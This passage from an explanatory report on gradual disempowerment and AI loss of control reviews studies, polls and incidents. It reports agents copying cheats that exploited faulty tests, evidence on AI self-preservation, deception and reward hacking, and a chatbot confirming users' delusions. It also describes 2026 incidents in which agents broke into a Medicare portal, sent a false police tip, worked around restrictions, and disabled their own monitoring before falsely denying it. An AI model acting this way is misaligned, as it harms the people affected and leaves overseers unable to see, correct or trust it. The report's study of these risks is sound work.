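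The habit didn't last long, however. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. For machines to develop a harmful culture of their own, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, bad habits would have to last much longer. They might last among agents that keep a shared memory for months, which Vaid didn't test.

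Some models also resisted the pressure completely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. That is encouraging, but a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

All the experiments involved programming, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Still, they are the closest thing here to a small-scale version of gradual disempowerment. No agent planned anything against people, but each did what the group seemed to accept, and the group's work moved away from what people had asked for.

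### Evidence about a sudden takeover

Researchers have also tested AI systems for abilities and habits that could help them take control by force or deceit. Risto Uuk and colleagues rated 19 such studies, which cover eight properties, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

| Property | What it means | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Making plans and carrying them out without help | Weakly plausible |
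| Autonomous replication | Copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that happened to give good results in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
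| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in, such as a test | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to achieve something | Weakly plausible |

Three of the authors judged whether each study really measured the property and covered all of it, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible". This rating describes how good the evidence is and doesn't mean that the event is unlikely.

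The main weakness is that no study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. For example, some models have resisted being switched off in tests, but the situations were so artificial that the models may have been playing a role. Strategic deception has the most evidence, with four of seven assessments finding reasonable if weak support for it. But most of the studies steered the model strongly towards deceiving people, so they can't show how often it would do so on its own.

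To prove that a model could spread copies of itself across the internet, researchers would have to let it try, which may be impossible to do responsibly. The evidence for the most dangerous abilities could therefore stay weak even if the danger is real.

The ratings also depend on the raters' standards. Under stricter standards, most of the properties would count as speculative, while under more generous ones the evidence for agency and deception would count as strong. The verdict on situational awareness would reverse. The studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results over dull ones.

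The assessment covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, and developers have since replaced those models. It also leaves out passive loss of control, so its conclusion isn't evidence for or against a peaceful handover. A peaceful handover is in one respect easier to study than a sudden takeover, because the danger lies in ordinary use. A pupil who relies on ChatGPT in a trial is doing much the same thing as a pupil who relies on it at home.

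### Decades and whole societies

No experiment can show how AI affects a whole society over decades. Researchers can't randomly choose twenty countries to hand their governments over to AI, then compare them with twenty others in 2060. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they have learned.

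If every pupil had AI, schools might change their exams and employers might stop asking for the skills that pupils had failed to learn. These changes could make the loss of skills harmless or permanent, and trials in single schools can't show which, even if their results are combined. The trials also mostly test each link in the argument separately, although the links affect one another. For example, people who have learned less may be worse at catching mistakes, and may then delegate more.

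The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could count the mistakes that pupils and overseers made, an advantage that a society might lose.

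## What the use of AI so far shows

Researchers can count the tasks people hand to AI more easily than the mistakes that follow, because everyday tasks have no answer key. These counts can mislead, because doing work is different from deciding what work to do. A manager who dictates a letter still decides what it says, whether a secretary or a machine types it.

### Code, paperwork and who decides

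Programmers at the leading AI companies have handed much of their work to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had submitted 22 sets of changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher said he no longer wrote any code. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, up from a few per cent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. TechSpot puts the AI-written share at Google at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024.

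These figures are easy to misread. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* responds to a post that reported a share of code as a share of people. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that the share depends on what one counts, for example, whether it includes single-use scripts, and that nobody knows how to work out from it how much faster engineers work.

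Anthropic's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. If people write a fifth of that, they write about 1.6 times as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all the code, so the 80% figure doesn't show that people have stopped programming. The increase in volume matters more for control, because an engineer who spends as many hours reading code as before can spend only an eighth as long on each line.

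The engineers still choose what to build, and they can reject what Claude writes. But a program contains hundreds of small decisions that their instructions don't cover, such as which data to keep and what happens when a payment fails. An engineer reviewing the code may not notice decisions they would have had to make if they had written it themselves. AI makes more of these decisions as it does more of the job in one go. Dario Amodei said in January that some of Anthropic's engineers now edit code instead of writing it, and predicted that AI might do most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months.

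Other industries have been slower. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes how more than 20 large companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with AI between 2023 and 2025. Workers mostly moved from doing a task to supervising it. At the hospital network Mass General Brigham, for example, an AI system drafted replies to patients' messages, and doctors and nurses edited the drafts. An investment firm used AI to draft proposals to new clients, which its staff then corrected.

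In these companies, people decided what AI would do. Staff at one insurer proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, a committee reviewed them, and about 30 went ahead. The companies gave AI tasks but seldom whole jobs. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of discretion over how AI changes work, and found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require.

Companies like these are still in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, since they set the goals, check the results and can drop a tool that disappoints them. But the evidence comes mostly from managers, who may overestimate how carefully their staff check AI's drafts. Google partly funded the research, and the companies were established firms that had chosen to take part. Most of their reviewers had learned the job before AI arrived. A nurse who has only ever edited drafts may be less able to spot a bad one than a nurse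 who has written thousands of replies.

Armstrong and Shah point out that supervising machines can be a good job or a bad one. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. AI could produce either kind of job. The duller kind would also be worse for human control because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, bored overseers stop paying attention.

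### Decisions people hand to a chatbot

People also ask AI what to do in their private lives, where no committee reviews the AI's suggestions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI systems read the conversations. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest. On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

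They use the term *situational disempowerment* for three things that can go wrong, each of them by degrees:

1. people misunderstand what is going on around them;
2. they judge what is good or right by standards that aren't really their own;
3. they act in ways that go against what they care about.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into thinking that jobs matter more than wildlife, which would distort her values. Or she could let it write her letter to the council because she is short of time, and the letter might not reflect what she thinks.

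A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They looked separately for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user later saying they regretted following the advice.

| Type | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
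| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but chatbots have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Milder cases are much more common, and their frequency varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%.

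Most of the reality distortion came from Claude agreeing with users. They described a suspicion, often about what somebody else was thinking, and Claude confirmed it with words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". Users then built on the suspicion and returned for more confirmation. In cases of action distortion, people asked for complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some regretted it afterwards, and some wrote "It wasn't me" about messages they had sent.

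In nearly all of these conversations, the users had asked for what they got, and they rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, for all three types. Approval was lower than average where people showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but higher than average where they had come to believe something false, which people don't usually realize.

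This gives some support to an assumption in Oberman's model of the travel app, that people approve of an adviser they rely on. Developers train AI systems on such approval using "preference models", which predict which answers people will like. In a test on 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers that one of Anthropic's preference models rated highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. So training on approval may not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to fix it.

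In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took months. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the rise, since rates also rose within those subjects. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users have technical failures to complain about, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. The trend is therefore weak evidence that people in general are handing over more of their judgement.

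The method misses a lot. It covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track someone who asks for advice every day for a year. It detects regret only if the user returns to the same conversation to express it. It can also overcount, because the AI raters make mistakes. They flagged some conversations as treating Claude as an authority when the users had in fact ordered Claude to call them "Master". The method also doesn't compare these users with people who took the same worries to a friend or a fortune-teller, who may well have agreed just as quickly that an ex-boyfriend was toxic.

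The definition of situational disempowerment also leaves out much of what this debate is about. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. If everyone followed an honest and sensible AI adviser in every decision, the rate of situational disempowerment might be close to zero, even though human control over the future would depend entirely on the adviser. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment.

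### An AI minister and an AI adviser

A few governments have given AI a formal title. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had been helping people get official documents online since that January. Rama said it would gradually be given the power to award contracts. Rama was legally responsible for Diella.

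The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a National AI System would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It would analyse decisions but have no vote. A separate government office uses AI to suggest changes to the law by comparing existing laws with court rulings and data on public services. Officials said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

Both countries gave up little formal control, since a prime minister can withdraw a chatbot and a cabinet can ignore an adviser. Their actual control depends on who writes the rules for scoring bids and how often ministers reject the system's advice. If ministers almost never reject it, an adviser without a vote could decide most questions, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect. But ministers who followed good advice on technical matters and rejected it on political ones would still be governing.

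A system's official title is a poor guide to its power. Australia's Robodebt software held no government office, but it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Benefit offices, tax departments and border checks are probably the first places to look for decisions that have passed to machines.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

Whether people can take work back from AI depends partly on whether they can still do it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals judge doctors' work by this share, called the adenoma detection rate.

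*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it in late 2021. There were 795 in the three months before and 648 in the three months after, when the centres used AI only on some days. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

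Without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or about 60 fewer patients per thousand. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become less attentive without the AI's prompts.

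The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the biggest falls, as one would expect if some of their earlier success had been luck.

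One of the study's figures is a further reason for doubt. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Earlier trials had suggested that AI adds about 8 percentage points, so if the patients had been similar in both periods, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. A change in the patients would explain why the rates after AI was introduced were so low, both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looked good in earlier trials partly because it had made doctors worse when they worked without it, and both explanations could be true.

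The fall also didn't extend to the most dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. They found cancer in 8 patients, compared with 6 earlier. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they are mildly reassuring.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that bears more directly on recovery. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

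| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI does. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.)

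That would be good news, but the trial is a weak test of recoverability. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and by then the group had had more time to learn. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline either.

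A comment on the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny, harmless growths while they miss the serious ones. Doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the colonoscopies done without AI. If that explanation is right, the usual detection rate could improve while patients got worse care, much as in Christiano's warning about getting what we can measure.

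The evidence that AI makes experts lose their skills is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, from Poland. The doctors in that study had all trained without AI and still worked without it some of the time. Doctors who used it every day for twenty years might not recover their skills as easily.

### Agents that broke the rules in 2026

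In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their AI agents had done things nobody wanted. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These were small cases of active loss of control, because the agents got around restrictions or misled people. They show how quickly people noticed the behavior and what people could do about it.

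In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case, and the police objected to the delay. Anthropic described this and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and usually worked around a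 restriction when it should have stopped.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is an example of people taking back access they had granted, and it seems to have been fairly easy, but nobody outside the company relied on those tests. By contrast, Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no company has yet shown that it could withdraw AI from work on that scale and carry on as before.

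The people affected also had little power to stop what was happening. The Philadelphia police could ignore a tip, but only Anthropic could restrict the model that sent it. Australia could protest and plan new rules, but only three months after the event. Recovery in these cases depended on the developer noticing the problem, admitting it and choosing to act.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless persistence at a task but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, if an agent can weaken automated monitoring, the people who rely on it lose the first step of the control loop, which is sensing what is going on.

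The disclosed cases can't show how many others have gone undiscovered. They also provide little evidence about passive loss of control, since in each of them people objected quickly once they knew. A list of such cases would never include an AI system that did its job well and slowly became indispensable.

### How to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major company decisions, how much culture it produces, and its use in making and applying the law. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that the researchers don't specify what level should prompt action. Most of these indicators also measure how much people use AI rather than how much influence they have lost.

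*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, makes this objection. If AI writes all of somebody's code, that person may have lost control or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews with users and checking whether people can still predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind is in control, while one who types prompts and picks the best result is closer to a curator.

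A mathematical measure called POWER roughly averages how well someone could achieve many different goals if they always made the best possible choice, without counting use. But the post imagines an AI that hands you a remote control for the universe and doesn't tell you what the buttons do. You would score very highly because you could in theory achieve almost anything, yet you would have no idea what to press. A commenter similarly points out that a programming language can produce any sound, but most people can do more musically with a piano.

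The post's most practical suggestion, which Mitchell and colleagues also make, is to plant errors and see whether overseers catch them. Counting how often people overrule AI doesn't show whether they are checking its work. A hospital manager who approves 99% of an AI system's staffing plans may be rubber-stamping them, or the plans may be good. If the manager also approves a planted plan that leaves the emergency room without staff on Saturday night, rubber-stamping is more likely. Another commenter warns that such tests catch only the failures people expect. The tests also miss institutions that correctly identify a fault but respond slowly, or don't respond because they fear liability.

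The table lists some of these indicators and a few others that follow from the argument so far.

| Indicator | Data so far | Would support the gradual picture | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Good, over many decades | A lasting fall as AI spreads and output grows | Little change long after AI does much of the work |
| AI's share of a task, such as coding | Companies' own figures | Little on its own | Little on its own |
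| Planted errors that overseers catch | Mostly experiments | People catch fewer the longer they supervise AI | People keep catching most of them |
| AI's role in company and government decisions | Interviews and announcements | Leaders approve nearly everything, including bad test proposals | Leaders often choose differently and can explain why |
| Distorted beliefs, values and actions in chats | One company's chatbot | Rates rise in random samples over several years | Rates stay flat or fall |
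| Time needed to work without AI again | Almost none | It grows every year | It stays short in real drills |

The best data are on labour's share of income, which has hardly moved so far in the United States. This is evidence against the claim that people have already lost their economic importance, but not against the forecast that they will, because in Korinek and Suh's model the collapse comes late and fast. Almost nobody collects data on how long it would take to go back to working without AI, though this is the most direct measure of recoverability and would probably give earlier warning.

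Some of that information would be easy to collect. AI services occasionally fail for a few hours, and a firm could record what its staff managed to finish in that time and what had to wait. A few hours without AI are much easier to get through than a year, but a firm that came to a standstill in an afternoon would learn that it depends heavily on AI.

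## What experts and the public expect

Few organisations record how much they depend on AI, so much of the debate about losing control rests on opinion. Researchers and pollsters have asked thousands of people what they expect, but their questions are mostly about extinction and other disasters, which a peaceful handover might never cause.

### Two outcomes in one question

The most widely quoted figure comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

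Other researchers were asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, or how likely AI was to cause it within the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance above 10%. The median answer to the question about control was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though it covers only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many of them were guessing.

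The question joins two outcomes with "or", so the answers are a poor guide to how likely researchers think a peaceful handover is. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a war like Skynet's and no other danger would answer 5%, and so would someone who is sure that people will survive but sees a 5% chance that they lose all influence over their future. Even the version that asks about losing control doesn't specify whether people lose it in a week or over fifty years. A researcher who expected a world like Asimov's might answer 0%, because they may not consider people who are safe and rich "severely" disempowered.

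AI Impacts published a reanalysis in December 2024 and a defence of its methods in October 2025, but its blog listed no newer survey round as of January 2026.

Others have put the same question to audiences that were probably already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% at a public event at Harvard. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer among 59 of them was 25%.

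The attendees understood "disempowerment" in very different ways, judging by their comments. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't call people disempowered as long as their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. A third counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survived, a definition that would probably exclude the future in "The Evitable Conflict".

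### What researchers worry about

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. In June and July 2024 they asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by hand. The table shows the most common worry and those related to control.

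| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Lack of human oversight | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Few researchers named disempowerment, but problems that could contribute to it were more common: overuse, uncritical use, loss of skills and lack of oversight. Together with disempowerment, these account for up to 11.5% of answers (less if some answers fell into several categories), about three times as many as existential risk. But a researcher who thinks colleagues trust chatbots too much isn't necessarily predicting that humanity will lose control of its future.

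The answers also show only people's main worry. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might still name fake news, because it is already happening. About 5% of the people invited completed the survey, six months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

### Experts on power and delegation

More recent surveys separate the risks better. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and change their answers. They estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

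The experts estimated that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, there was an 18% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power in a few hands and about a 17% chance from misaligned AI, which pursues the wrong goals. Of the 59 safety leaders who met in February, 43 wanted their field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to take over.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the study's thresholds than a gradual social change doing so. The five-year limit also leaves out most of a process that could take decades.

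Elon University asked experts more directly about delegation, and 56% expected AI to influence, guide or control "nearly all" or "most" human activities and decisions (Anderson and Rainie, 2026, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*). This result is hard to interpret because it groups influence with control. A satnav, for example, influences a driver's route without choosing the destination. The Center Square describes the canvass as nonscientific. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 experts between late December and mid-February, and 386 responded.

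The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. By this definition, AI systems taking permanent charge without hurting anyone would not count as a catastrophe. The same survey asked whether large economies would become less democratic, which is closer to a gradual loss of human control, although politicians can weaken a democracy without AI.

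### Forecasts by individuals

Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human control in a 2019 essay, but in November 2026 he warned of a fast one. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

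Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A completed peaceful handover could also meet this definition, but the danger he describes is sudden. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that if developers don't slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance they will have superintelligence within a year. He expects that people would then have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%.

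Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in an AI takeover, but says that even if they didn't, it would end "human sovereignty and self-determination".

Most other estimates are of the probability of extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a much lower figure from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. It also treats Toby Ord's 2020 estimate as one of extinction, although Ord was estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

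| Who | What they estimate | Chance | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | About 50% | Sudden |
| Critch, 2024 | People gradually cede control and go extinct | 50% | Gradual |
| Hinton | Extinction after losing control of superintelligence | 50% | Either |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | About 10% | Either |
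| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction, or nearly, from AI by 2100 | About 3% | Either |

The three estimates of 50% are for different events, so they don't support one another as much as they seem to. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the AI company heads Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%, but Amodei's covers people misusing AI as well as AI going wrong by itself.

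Ryan Greenblatt's guesses are more useful because he separates takeover from what happens to people afterwards. He thinks that if AI systems took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. Another researcher mostly agrees with him and puts the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35%. Together these guesses imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover (0.35 × 0.25) and about a 26% chance that humanity would survive under machines it couldn't remove.

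There is no comparable set of numbers for a peaceful handover. The closest is Davidson's rough guess that the dangers he takes more seriously are ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though alignment succeeds.

### Why the probabilities are hard to trust

Saeri and colleagues say that estimates of AI takeover are especially hard to calibrate because there are no past cases. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Nobody can check takeover estimates this way, and if a takeover did happen, it might be too late to learn from the result. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

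That doesn't show that the superforecasters are right, since they have proved their skill mostly on ordinary events over a few years. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about safety arguments were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people more concerned, or perhaps only people who are already concerned bother to learn them. A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is right.

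Timing also makes a large difference. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. Christiano expects AI at least that capable much sooner, but he says the three to six months before his statement were especially alarming, and most of that period came after the panel answered. The panel's forecasts could change a lot in the next round.

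### What the American public fears

Americans are worried about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked them about violent outcomes. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Neither option covers the concern that society could run well but people would no longer decide anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same month that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people.

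Politics now seems to affect how people answer surveys about AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, but only 44% of conservatives. Both groups had seen the same progress in AI, so the gap probably has more to do with American politics than with the danger.

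People may also say that a catastrophe is likely without treating it as urgent. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *NEW POLL*). Voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI might feel powerless to prevent it, or they might not have meant their first answer very seriously.

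### Whether people mind losing control itself

Pollsters could identify people who object to losing control itself by asking whether they would accept an AI government that was certain to make them healthier and richer but that they could never vote out. Some questions in these surveys come close to this, but none presents the choice as clearly.

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults to imagine that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% wanted both AI and a human to read their scans, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. The 81% may simply have wanted the best diagnosis, since two readers can catch each other's mistakes. The 14% chose the reader described as less accurate, though some of them probably didn't believe the AI was better. A computer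 scientist at Quinnipiac interprets the result as a lack of trust.

In the same poll, 80% said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and set their tasks and schedule. The question didn't mention any harm, though people might have pictured a bad boss.

The evidence about government is clearer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people consistently considered decisions made entirely by AI illegitimate, but accepted AI more readily when it supported human officials. This resembles the philosophers' distinction between governing well and having the right to govern.

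*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested something closer to a successful handover. Researchers gave 1,198 people descriptions of how a government decided matters of tax, welfare and bail. Human officials made the decisions in some descriptions, while others involved AI and stressed either its benefits or a problem, such as the government coming to depend on it or citizens being unable to challenge it. People rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

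Descriptions of AI's benefits increased people's trust in government but made them feel less in control. Descriptions of its problems reduced both their trust and their sense of control. People can therefore notice a loss of control even when they expect better government. They don't necessarily object to that loss, though, and their greater trust suggests that some thought it was worth it. When asked how much AI the government should use, 49% of people chose less and 19% chose more, though about three-fifths of the descriptions had just stressed a problem.

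People's wishes can also change quickly. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after tools like ChatGPT became popular. In the later survey, far fewer people wanted AI to make medical and prison-release decisions while a human could only intervene. Support for this arrangement rose only for hiring, and only slightly, from about 18% to 20%.

Americans also expect to lose some independence themselves. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked US adults how AI would affect 12 human capacities over the next ten years. The Center reports that people expected more harm than good for all 12, including agency, which is roughly the ability to make one's own choices and act on them. They were mostly more pessimistic than the experts who had answered the same questions six months earlier.

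Polls are better evidence of such values than of the chance of takeover, because people know what they want better than they know the future. The results give some support to Jedlička's expectation that people would resist, especially if an employer or government handed over control openly. They give less reason to expect resistance when people hand over control through small conveniences. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, but 51% had used AI for research, 20% for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. People who say they would never work for an AI supervisor may still accept one if every employer in town uses the same software.
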